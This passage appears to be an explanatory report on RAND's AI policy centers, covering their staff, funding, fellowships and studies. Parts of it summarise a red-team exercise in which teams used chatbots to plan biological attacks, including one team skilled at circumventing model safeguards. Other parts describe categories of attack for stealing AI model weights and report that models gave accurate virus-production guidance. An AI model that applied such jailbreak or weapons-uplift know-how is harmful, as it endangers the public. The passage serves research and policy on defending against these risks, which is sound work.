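According to an Aspen Security Forum biography, Jeff Alstott has a business degree from Indiana University and a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks, and has published research on subjects ranging from animal behavior to technology forecasting. He worked on AI, biosecurity and forecasting as a program manager at IARPA, then served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and on the National Security Council.

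His title at the science office was assistant director for technology competition and risks, according to SCAI, and TASP later described its subject in almost the same words. He put it more bluntly to Schneider: "It's beat China and don't die." Matheny, RAND's president and a former director of IARPA, already knew his work when RAND chose him as TASP's first director. Politico reports that the two men had worked together in the Biden White House.

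Alstott also kept a role in government while he ran TASP. In April 2025 he was an expert at the National Science Foundation, where he ran a program on forecasting technology and getting better returns from research spending.

He told Schneider that his job was to know who reports to whom. He even learned government staff's middle names, because an official email address may contain the middle initial. He called the person who would make a decision "Bob," and thought an analyst should give Bob the answer in a usable form, often one page instead of 300. He had no social media presence and said TASP's influence went well beyond its public papers.

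A private briefing may reach Bob sooner than a report, but other researchers cannot check it for mistakes. Alstott partly acknowledged this drawback when he said that he might have gone too far in that direction and that the center perhaps ought to publish more.

Matan Chorev, who has run GER since March 2026, came from diplomacy. Before RAND he was principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which works on long-term foreign policy. According to his RAND biography, he also wrote speeches for Deputy Secretary of State William J. Burns, served in Morocco and Yemen for the U.S. Agency for International Development, and was chief of staff of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He has degrees in political science, cello performance, and law and diplomacy. He had experience in planning and in running a research organization, but the technical knowledge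 had to come from the centers under him.

Former officials can also become a liability when the administration changes. Matheny's and Alstott's contacts from the Biden White House were an advantage in 2023 but must have lost much of their value when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The same connections made it easier for Republicans to portray RAND's AI work as an extension of Biden's policy.

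### Staff from the AI risk community

Kyle Kilian's career is an example of the overlap between government and the AI risk community. According to Foresight Institute's *Kyle Kilian*, he spent over a decade in defense and intelligence and has a degree in data science and cyber intelligence from the National Intelligence University. He was a fellow of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2022, deputy director of the Transformative Futures Institute, which tries to anticipate AI risks, and a research lead at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. RAND then hired him as an analyst of AI and information security, focusing on distant global risks from new technology. The profile does not name his center at RAND, but his subject matches GER's.

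A manager at TASP or CAST would have found such a candidate close to ideal. He had spent years on the dangers the center was meant to study, and he already knew how an intelligence agency works, a background most members of the AI risk community lack.

The center also recruited through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND, and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows, so the same donor funded research at RAND and, through Horizon, some of the researchers there. Matheny was also on Horizon's board, according to a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent him from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

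A Horizon fellowship does not prove that a person belonged to the AI risk community. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico that the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and that its fellows disagreed about it. Open Philanthropy said the same. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also promised to value ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. At most, this evidence shows that the fellowship probably appealed to people who already worried about such risks.

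People at the center could take these risks seriously without expecting a catastrophe within a few years. Alstott's median estimate for when an AI system could do every economically and militarily relevant task as well as a human was the early 2040s.

Recruits from the AI risk community had studied dangerous AI before most government staff had read anything about it. Alstott thought this early preparation very valuable, because TASP tried to have answers ready before policymakers asked for them. But these recruits could not give the center credibility with people who considered the concern speculative. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would lead to the wrong policies and draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, answered that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks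 and other effects of AI at the same time. RAND is large enough to do both, but his reply is less of an answer to Raji's worry about Congress, which has limited time for the subject.

Some of the center's work needed people from several backgrounds. Lennart Heim, for instance, specialized in computing power. For the electricity study, Alstott teamed RAND energy researchers, who would know which changes could free capacity on the grid, with specialists in the computers behind frontier AI, who would know how much electricity the chips were likely to need.

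### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

RAND's best-known connection with a frontier lab was through Matheny, whom Anthropic named in September 2023 as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company.

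Critics objected because RAND was advising the government on rules for companies such as Anthropic. Matheny was an Anthropic trustee that autumn, while RAND was helping the White House with its executive order on AI. He had also recommended that Congress consider licensing for advanced AI. Raji feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, including Anthropic. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners," so Matheny's recommendation differed from the company's position.

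Hiday told Politico that RAND had reviewed the trust seat for potential conflicts of interest, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee." That addresses whether Matheny would make money from Anthropic's success, but the two roles can conflict even without a financial stake. A trustee is supposed to help Anthropic fulfill its purpose, while RAND's president is supposed to give the government advice that may hurt Anthropic.

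Matheny left the trust in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic announced his appointment. Anthropic said he stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a comment under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Politico published its article on RAND's part in the executive order in mid-December, but Anthropic's explanation does not mention the article, and he may have decided to leave before it appeared.

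The departure attracted so little notice that the Senate Commerce Committee letter still called him a trustee in September 2024. The letter cites Anthropic's original announcement, so the committee probably relied on an old page. Anthropic's explanation of the departure, which carries a date, is better evidence. It also suggests that the earlier review had not settled the matter, since there would have been no need to preempt a conflict that RAND had fully ruled out.

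It is unclear how much power Matheny gave up. Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough for outsiders to tell whether they could. If he was right, Matheny had less influence over the company than his position implied, though his duties as a trustee were the same.

The second tie was to OpenAI. The Senate committee's letter identifies Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, as an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND. An adjunct post is a much weaker tie than the presidency. The letter does not give her start date at RAND, so it does not show whether she held both positions at once or for how long. It also does not link her to TASP or to any RAND study of AI, or include an example of something RAND did differently because of her.

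Open Philanthropy, RAND's principal donor for this work, also had ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended its October 2023 gift, was then on Anthropic's board, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in the company. Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit back into his philanthropy. Muehlhauser later left the board.

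Hiday said RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." Those guidelines cover money coming into RAND, but Matheny's and McCauley's outside positions raise the separate question of whether people at RAND have obligations to the companies they study. RAND's *Robert M. Case* names the general counsel as the organization's ethics and compliance officer, so such questions presumably go to his office. When they concern the president, a review by RAND's trustees would be more convincing than one by a member of the president's management. Politico's article does not report who reviewed Matheny's seat.

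### Where people went next

Most of the documented moves by senior leaders were within RAND. Jim Mitre, for example, left GER to become RAND's chief research officer, responsible for upholding its standards of quality and independence.

The best evidence about the rest of the staff is TASP's job notice. According to the notice, former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the Commerce and Defense departments, Congress, the European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, other think tanks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some had started their own organizations. RAND was advertising a job, so it naturally chose the most impressive destinations, and it gave no names or numbers. It may also have counted former fellows as staff.

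People moved from RAND to the frontier labs, but moves in the other direction are hard to find. This creates a possible conflict of interest that a rule about donors does not cover. A researcher on a one-year contract has to think about the next job almost from the start, and the highest-paying employer may be a lab the researcher is studying.

Alstott saw staff moving into government as one of the center's purposes. He told Schneider that a 24-year-old who came to RAND and obtained a clearance there would be better placed for the next job, whether at RAND, in the Defense Department or in the intelligence agencies.

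## The fellowship program

A fellowship was the easiest way into the center for a newcomer like Alstott's 24-year-old. RAND advertised the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship in 2023 and renamed it the Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship after the 2025 merger. An early notice, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, states the program's purpose as developing "new generations of policy analysts and implementors." Implementors carry out policies, so RAND presumably expected some fellows to end up in government.

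Gifts made the program possible. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he divided it between a research fund and "a technology policy training program," which was very probably the fellowship. Later gifts, including one in May 2025 according to *Emerging Technology Initiatives*, also went partly to the training program.

### Who can apply

Applicants range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Fellows can work full-time or part-time. A fellowship typically starts at six months, and RAND can extend it to a total of three years. Fellows in the United States receive between $40,000 and $200,000, plus help with health and dental insurance, while pay in Britain depends on experience.

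The pay figures come from a later version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* on an effective altruism website, which labels the text as AI-generated. They are probably right. A small newsletter, That Black Chemist, gives the same range as a yearly stipend and adds applications are open all year. RAND's page about joining CAST confirms the length of the fellowship.

The wide pay range reflects how different the fellows are. Ashley Lin was still finishing a bachelor's and a master's degree at Georgetown during her fellowship, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*. Matt Chessen had been a career diplomat and led the State Department's AI strategy, according to Lawfare's *Matt Chessen*. A bachelor's degree alone would not have qualified Lin for the center's residencies, which also required five years of experience.

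Fellows must live in the United States or Britain and be eligible for a government security clearance. For its staff posts of research scientist and resident, RAND only preferred clearance eligibility. Eligibility requires citizenship in the United States, and either citizenship or at least 12 months' residence in Britain. A Canadian chip engineer living in California could therefore apply to become a resident but not a fellow. After a year in London, the same engineer could apply for the fellowship.

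RAND may have asked more of the junior position because it meant the fellowship partly as preparation for government, where many of the relevant jobs require a clearance, and because a fellow might join a classified project. But eligibility is only a first step, and investigations can take months, so a six-month fellow could easily leave before getting a clearance.

### A week under the 2023 terms

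Matheny told Schneider that fellows could decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time. They spent the remaining 20 percent on policy analysis for officials.

Suppose Brandt, a recent computer science graduate, joins full-time in autumn 2023 to study how a foreign intelligence service might break into an AI data center. From Monday to Thursday he works on his own question, reading about past intrusions, interviewing engineers and drafting a paper. On Wednesday he also meets his mentor, a senior researcher. Matheny said senior researchers often help by noticing that a problem resembles an earlier RAND project, so the mentor might send Brandt to a colleague who has studied how to guard military bases.

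On Friday Brandt joins a team working on chip supplies for the Defense Department. He has to explain his part in terms an official can use. Matheny said fellows might deal with an assistant secretary of defense or state, which would be unusual access for someone who had just left university.

Brandt would not have to do client work every Friday. The early notice allowed client work "up to an average of one day per week," so he could work full-time on the chip study for a month and then do no client work for the next four months. The notice also described client work as an opportunity, whereas Matheny described it as a standard part of the job. If the notice is the better guide, a fellow could spend the entire week on independent research.

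The fellowship pays for Brandt's time in advance, so he can start work on a question before anyone in government thinks to ask it. Keller has much less freedom because she needs sponsors' projects to pay for her time. Matheny said that early RAND used freedom like Brandt's partly "to get people in the door" before putting them to work on practical problems. Fellows spend one day in five on practical work.

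Fellows could also waste their four free days, because a recent graduate may not know which questions matter to officials or which ones RAND has already answered. A good mentor can prevent much of this, but the notices do not specify how much time a mentor gives each fellow.

### How the terms changed

The early notice offered a first term of one year and up to two more years. RAND later cut the first term to six months and kept the three-year maximum. Staff posts, by contrast, seem to have lengthened from one year at TASP to two or three at CAST. RAND may have wanted the fellowship to be a trial, after which promising fellows could stay on or apply for a longer post.

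If Brandt gives one day a week to clients, his six-month fellowship leaves him about 104 working days for his own study, before subtracting holidays. Alstott's electricity study took about twice as long. A six-month fellow has to choose a small question, join a study already under way, or count on an extension.

RAND also narrowed what fellows could study. The first fellows could do "in-depth, independent research on an area of technology and security policy." Later fellows worked on the center's own research areas, and since December 2025 CAST has considered only applicants who want to work on AI security, technology policy and governance, or biosecurity. Biosecurity presumably includes CAST's work on outbreaks, mirror biology and the misuse of AI in biotechnology. Computing power, energy and AI research tools are also CAST research areas, but they are not on the December list.

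Brandt could still apply with his data center project. Lin, whose interests include semiconductors and energy, would probably have to present her project as technology policy. Both now need a subject that suits an existing CAST team. Fellows are therefore more likely to get good supervision, but they lose some of the independence that Matheny advertised in 2023.

The client work may have changed too, since neither the later notice *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* nor RAND's current summary of the fellowship mentions it. These omissions are weak evidence that RAND dropped it, because the notice is another AI-generated text and the summary is only a paragraph long. According to the same notice, fellows can work remotely or from a RAND office, preferably in San Francisco or Washington. San Francisco makes sense for a center that studies the frontier labs, since several of them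 are based there.

### The Stanton fellowship as a model

RAND already had a similar program for research on nuclear weapons. Since 2010, a foundation that Frank Stanton created has paid for Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows to come to RAND. Stanton was president of the broadcaster CBS and chaired RAND's board from 1961 to 1967. In 1954, President Eisenhower appointed him to a committee that planned for the country's survival after a nuclear attack, where he was responsible for communications.

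| | Stanton fellowship | TASP, later CAST fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear security | Technology and security, now three fields |
| Applicants | Doctoral students, recent doctorates, junior faculty | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals |
| Length | One year, starting in September | One year at first, now six months, up to three years in total |
| Place | Santa Monica, Washington or Pittsburgh | Remote or in an office, U.S. or U.K. |
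| Pay | $75,000, $110,000 or $137,000, by academic rank | $40,000–$200,000 in the U.S. |
| Client work | Up to one day a week | Up to one day a week under TASP |
| Places | Up to two a year | No published limit |

RAND kept the Stanton program's basic arrangement, in which fellows do independent research and can spend up to a day a week on client work. It also seems to have borrowed some of that program's wording, such as the aim of developing "the next generation of thought leaders" and the description of fellows as "associated with" client-sponsored research. An older notice, Drexel University's *Stanton Fellowship*, shows that RAND once expected Stanton fellows to spend about a quarter of their time on client projects, which it later reduced to an optional day a week.

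The biggest change was that the center's fellowship accepted people without doctorates. All 32 Stanton fellows on RAND's list had a doctorate or were working on one. Stanton applicants need two letters of recommendation and a project proposal, and doctoral students must also submit at least three dissertation chapters. A committee of RAND faculty and outside experts chooses among them. This works for nuclear security, which universities have taught for decades. In 2023 few professors had written about how to protect model weights, so a fellowship that required a dissertation on such a subject would have had very few applicants. Accepting people without doctorates let RAND recruit engineers and officials, but it gave up a convenient test of whether someone could finish a long piece of research.

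Stanton fellows must produce studies that add to general knowledge of nuclear security, and UBC's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* notes that RAND considers their written work for publication. The notices for the technology fellowship offer research and mentoring but do not require a publication. The lack of a requirement suits Alstott's preference for advising officials privately, but it makes a fellow's work harder for outsiders to judge.

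The Stanton program continues under Sarah Harting, a senior defense researcher, according to her RAND page, *Sarah Harting*. It had no fellows in 2023–2024, the technology fellowship's first year, but it had also had none in 2017–2018, so the new fellowship was not necessarily the cause. RAND's *Site Map* lists both fellowships alongside others for the Air Force, homeland security and the National Defense Research Institute.

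### The fellows and where they went

RAND publishes neither a list of its technology fellows nor a total, though it gives the name, year and degrees of every Stanton fellow. CAST's staff page names only the center's leaders. If people apply to the technology fellowship all year, it may not have yearly cohorts.

Alstott's estimate of 50 to 100 people at TASP is a rough ceiling on the number of fellows in 2025, because it also includes researchers and support staff. If Matheny had put half of the April 2023 gift into stipends of $120,000, the middle of the range, it would have paid for about 23 fellows for a year. Both assumptions could be far off, but they suggest a program several times the size of Stanton's.

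Seven fellows whose careers are public show whom RAND chose, though they are not a random sample:

- Chessen led work on the geopolitics of AGI. TASP had a team on that subject before RAND listed a separate center for it.
- Christian Chung spent over a decade in the U.S. intelligence agencies. CNAS's *Christian Chung* describes him as a doctoral student at Princeton and a Navy Reserve intelligence officer as well as a fellow.
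- Gabriel Kulp, who was pursuing a doctorate in AI, worked on defending the most sensitive AI data centers. According to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, he was also starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment.
- Lin had researched AI governance and Chinese technology at CSET, Matheny's former think tank, among other places.
- Marianne Lu has a degree from Stanford and a contributor page at the legal publication Lawfare, *Marianne Lu*.
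- Michael Aird co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, until November 2023. IAPS's *Michael Aird* also mentions an earlier position at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Matheny had once worked.
- Gaurav Sett has two computer science degrees from Georgia Tech.

Sett's next step is the best documented. After the fellowship he became a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy and an assistant policy researcher at RAND, according to RAND's *Gaurav Sett*. IFP's *Gaurav Sett* also lists him as a non-resident fellow at IFP, another think tank. RAND's doctoral students work on its projects as part of their training, so his RAND post is not a permanent job. The degree takes three to five years.

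RAND's job notices are still the main evidence of moves into government. The notice for AI policy research residents at TASP lists more destinations than the one for research scientists, including Anthropic, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a federal body for testing AI models), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of AI chips). It confirms that the center's alumni reached offices with power over AI policy, but neither notice makes clear which of them had been fellows.

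Even a full list of fellows' later jobs would not prove that the fellowship led to them. Chessen and Chung had long government careers before they came to RAND, so a return to government would be little evidence of what they learned there. Sett and Lin would provide better evidence because they arrived early in their careers. The ideal comparison would be with applicants whom RAND nearly accepted, but RAND has published no data for that comparison.

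Publications are also hard to count. Sett's RAND page lists one publication. Other fellows' work may appear under the center's name, in outside journals or in private briefings, and some of it, such as Kulp's prototypes, isn't written work.

### Donors and the training of officials

The case for such a program is that governments have too few people who understand AI. Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network agreed on this in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon fellowship, hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. He said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists cannot overpower them.

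RAND's fellowship addresses the shortage in two ways. Engineers such as Sett and Kulp can learn how policy works, and former officials such as Chessen get time to study the technology. A government office would struggle to give a new employee four days a week to do either.

The objection is that whoever pays for the training also influences who is available to advise the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, saw Open Philanthropy's network as an attempt at "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding." He also thought it was clever of the effective altruism movement to reach students early, at university, because the views they form then tend to last. A fellowship that accepts undergraduates is open to the same criticism.

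Most of the critics were thinking of Horizon's fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that such fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and certainly should not draft legislation on them. His objection applies much less to RAND's fellows, because they work at RAND, and officials who receive their analysis know its source and can ignore it. It would become relevant if a fellow took a government job, but the government would then be paying the fellow's salary.

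RAND's spokesperson cited its guidelines against influence from funders to defend its recommendations on AI, not the fellowship, and the guidelines do not fully answer this objection. A donor can affect which subjects people are trained in without influencing any research conclusions. If gifts pay for fellows in AI security and biosecurity, officials will find more candidates who know those fields, but no more who have studied how AI affects bias or privacy, subjects that Venkatasubramanian's side of the debate considers more urgent. Some of the fellows who are hired may later commission research from RAND on the subjects they studied there.

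But this is true of any donor who pays for training in a particular field. The Stanton Foundation has funded such training in nuclear security since 2010, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund technology fellows in Congress. There is also no sign that Open Philanthropy picked fellows or their topics, though it had little need to, because it chose to support a man whose priorities it already shared.

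How RAND recruited fellows probably affected their views more than any donor's instructions did. An effective altruism website listed the fellowship, at one point under "global catastrophic risks." *Michael Aird*, a career profile on The Org, lists him as the fellowship's coordinator. The Org is a weak source, but if the profile is right, someone from the AI risk community helped run the program. But That Black Chemist advertised the fellowship to a general audience of scientists, and Chung and Chessen had spent most of their careers in government.

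David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." RAND names its division's donors, and Open Philanthropy disclosed its gifts, but neither identifies which fellows the money paid for. RAND could fix this by publishing a list like the one it keeps for Stanton fellows, with each person's field and next job, though it might have to leave out a few who went into intelligence work.

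## How the center chose, ran and checked its research

RAND says that much of CAST's research is self-initiated. This gives researchers more freedom, but they have no sponsor to tell them if a question is useless, so the center's managers and RAND's reviewers have to make that judgment.

### From a question to a publication

TASP's staff tried to guess what a policymaker would ask "in six months or six years," as Alstott told Schneider. When other think tanks took up a subject, TASP sometimes left it to them. Alstott thought a center should have some people working on distant possibilities and others on decisions a few years away, because nobody could know which forecasts would turn out right.

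Sometimes he picked the question himself. He took a while to see how serious the shortage of electricity for AI could become, but then he put together a team and told it exactly what to produce. This approach was quick, though it relied heavily on one person's sense of what was coming.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a CAST report, shows the later steps. The team tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software and carry out a series of steps on their own. They describe the research as "independently initiated" and thank two colleagues for reviewing the project proposal. So there was at least one check before the work began, although they do not say who could have rejected the proposal. The team had 15 authors, including Steph Guerra, who heads the center's work on AI and biotechnology. Three other people handled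 quality assurance, and two peer reviewers read the report.

Reviewers use common standards that RAND first issued in 1997 and last revised in 2022. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Under rigor, recommendations must follow logically from the findings, and under transparency, researchers must document their assumptions, data and limitations. RAND applies the standards at the start of a project, during the work and when reviewing a draft. The standards are principles with no pass mark, so reviewers must judge, for example, how many test subjects a study needs. RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who paid for published work, according to RAND's *Research Integrity*.

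At first, GER shared this checking with NSRD, one of RAND's older defense divisions. In the study of AI and biological attacks that RAND published in January 2024, Mouton and colleagues thank Alstott for overseeing the portfolio that included their research. They thank an NSRD program for overseeing quality assurance and an NSRD manager for the final management review. GER then coordinated a last round of checks. TASP therefore directed the work, gifts helped pay for it, and NSRD did much of the checking. Lee and colleagues, writing two years later, do not mention NSRD.

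At least nine people reviewed the 2024 study by Mouton and colleagues, but a simple arithmetic error remained. The study reports 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years and gives the share as 0.0001 percent, when it is about 0.017 percent. The error does not affect the main finding.

Careful review also takes time, and the center found ways to publish sooner. CAST released Lee and colleagues' report after quality assurance but without professional copyediting. The center published both of its best-known early studies in two stages, with a preliminary paper in 2023 and a final report in 2024. The risk is that readers remember the preliminary version. RAND publicized the first biology paper with examples of what its teams had asked the AI models, months before it could report whether the answers had helped the teams.

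The center shares its results in several forms. Research reports present findings, while RAND's shorter Expert Insights papers present perspectives on current issues. RAND also publishes conference proceedings, such as *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026), from a workshop it held with the organization Helena. The center gives other results to officials in briefings or written advice.

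### Decision support

TASP called its work "policy R&D," presumably because the staff developed policy options much as engineers develop prototypes, often before anyone had asked for them. RAND also used the term "decision support" in a job notice for the center, without defining it. Judging by the duties listed, it meant working out options when a specific question came up or when there was a brief chance to change a policy. One team did "rapid-response work for decisionmakers" alongside longer studies for publication. As a recent example, RAND cited responses to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan.

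Alstott explained the purpose of such work using "activation energy," the chemistry term for the energy needed to start a reaction. He applied it to the political effort needed to get a policy adopted. Analysis can lower that effort by helping an official choose or by giving the official an argument that persuades others.

The electricity study is his best example. In 2024 he asked for a table listing every energy measure that the executive branch could take on its own authority. The researchers had to estimate how many gigawatts each measure would free up on the grid, and could then sort the measures from largest to smallest.

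Suppose an official has enough influence to push through one measure this year, and industry has been telling her about a shortage of gas turbines. In the table, turbines would add 5 gigawatts and a change in the rules for existing power plants would add 40 (both figures are invented). That gives her a reason to change her plans and a number to show her superiors. Alstott describes a similar case, in which his team told officials that the turbine shortage was real, but that other measures would produce far more power and needed only changes to domestic rules.

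The ranking is easy to use because it leaves out so much, including what each measure costs and who would oppose it. Ranking by gigawatts also rests on the assumption that the country should produce more power for AI, although Alstott said the table had nothing to do with what fit a political ideology. The estimates are rough too. The published report gave a very wide range for the total gain, so an official should not read much into a small difference between two rows. In its review of 2025, RAND singled out better transmission lines, fuller use of existing connection rights and the mapping of sites for future plants.

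Critics can check the published electricity study, but not the private advice that Alstott favored. RAND's transparency standard asks for documentation "to the greatest extent feasible," which could be very little when an official needs one page by the afternoon. The standards set no separate procedure for such a page, although RAND may have internal guidance. Outsiders could therefore know least about the center's most influential advice.

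### Securing AI model weights

The study of how to protect model weights also sorted a large problem into categories that officials and companies could use. An interim version appeared in 2023, and RAND announced the final report in its newsletter *Securing AI Model Weights* on May 30, 2024.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the final report. It belonged mainly to Nevo's Meselson Center, whose address it gives for contact, but its authors also included Alstott of TASP and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, an outside company. Matheny, RAND's president, was an author of the interim version but not the final one, so the final reviewers did not have to judge his work.

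The researchers first listed the ways somebody could steal weights. They found 38 methods of attack in nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. One category is running unauthorized code on a company's systems. An attacker might exploit a flaw that the company has been slow to fix, or a "zero-day," a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Another is misusing existing passwords and other credentials.

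Next the researchers graded the attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company Lahav now runs, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. The researchers estimated how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker. For example, many criminals could exploit an unpatched flaw, but using a series of zero-days is more realistic for an intelligence service.

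Finally, the researchers defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks. Each higher level is meant to keep out stronger attackers. RAND wanted to give AI developers and policymakers a shared language for discussing security. With these levels, an official can ask labs which one they meet and compare their answers. This is more useful than asking whether their model weights are secure, because every lab would say yes.

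The feasibility estimates are hard to test because the most capable spies keep their methods secret. But the list of attacks seems stable, since VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* gives the interim count as about 40, close to the final 38.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND formally reviewed the final report. RAND also thanked several others for help with editing, reviewing or strategy, including Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, a donor to the project. It is unclear what help he gave. Vermeer later reviewed another CAST report on AI security, which cites the study of weights.

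RAND's claim that many frontier labs now use the standard is difficult to assess. RAND makes the claim in its interview with Nevo but names no lab there. "Use" could mean that a company meets a certain level, or only that its staff talk about levels.

The labs already cared about protecting their model weights before the report came out. In December 2023, Anthropic's chief information security officer told VentureBeat that protecting the weights of the company's Claude model was his top priority. Nevo pointed out that, months before his interim report, companies had promised the White House they would secure their weights. The study probably did more to give the labs a way to describe and compare their security than to persuade them to take it seriously.

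### Can a chatbot help plan a biological attack?

Mouton and colleagues ran an exercise to test whether language models would help a group plan a biological attack more than the internet alone would. By 2023, people had collected many alarming answers from chatbots, but such answers prove little if the same information is easy to find online. The exercise used models from the summer of 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, though the design is still instructive.

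Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the firm Gryphon Scientific, played malicious groups in teams of three. Twelve teams formed the main comparison, with three working on each of four scenarios. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. RAND assigned the teams at random and suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the written plan.

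Eight experts then judged the plans. Four scored biological feasibility and four scored operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert first scored the plans alone, and then they met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained it first, then the expert who gave the highest did. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final score.

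Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This method gives a plan that is strong on only one side a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
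|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory.

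The study found no statistically significant effect, but its sample was very small, with only four teams in the control group. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with the models to 0.8 points better. The study would probably have missed a half-point improvement in the plans.

Differences between people mattered more. Three extra teams worked on the third scenario with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third team was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, it started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar cut would have put this team behind the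 best regular team. Its success in biology also seems to have come from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the model.

The safeguards also affected the results. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to searching the internet. The study therefore measured the help a team could get from the models as companies offered them in 2023, which may have been less than the models could have given without the safeguards.

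Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because they admitted that the teams' inexperience or the study's design could have produced a null result whether or not the models were dangerous. They did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they recommended larger tests and continued monitoring.

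The finding is modest evidence of RAND's independence, because it did not suit people who were already worried about AI and biological weapons, including some of the center's supporters. The Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of…* shared the finding partly because its writer had passed along earlier claims of danger and thought it important to publicize a negative result. The post also pointed out that the study was sensitive to differences between teams.

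### What RAND found in 2025 and 2026

RAND's later work is more worrying. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reported that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance, in conversation, on producing a virus chosen as a test case. They concluded that AI could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon.

The main argument of Brent and McKelvey's paper, published in RAND's Expert Insights series, is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only by working in a laboratory. Many safety assessments treat the need for this skill as a barrier that a chatbot cannot remove. Brent and McKelvey argued that a model can put much of what an attacker needs into words, and they cited a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. But one bomb maker's success is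 limited evidence about biology, and accurate instructions don't prove that a user could follow them.

In February 2026, RAND published a study that tested eight AI agents on designing DNA segments, operating a benchtop machine that makes DNA, and writing laboratory instructions. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts, though their performance varied, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026). In *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher credits both this study and Brent and McKelvey's paper to CAST.

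Lee and colleagues studied an earlier step, whether agents can choose and run the specialized software that biologists use. This matters because such software normally takes an expert to operate, so an agent that can run it might remove a barrier for people without training. They tested seven models in two ways:

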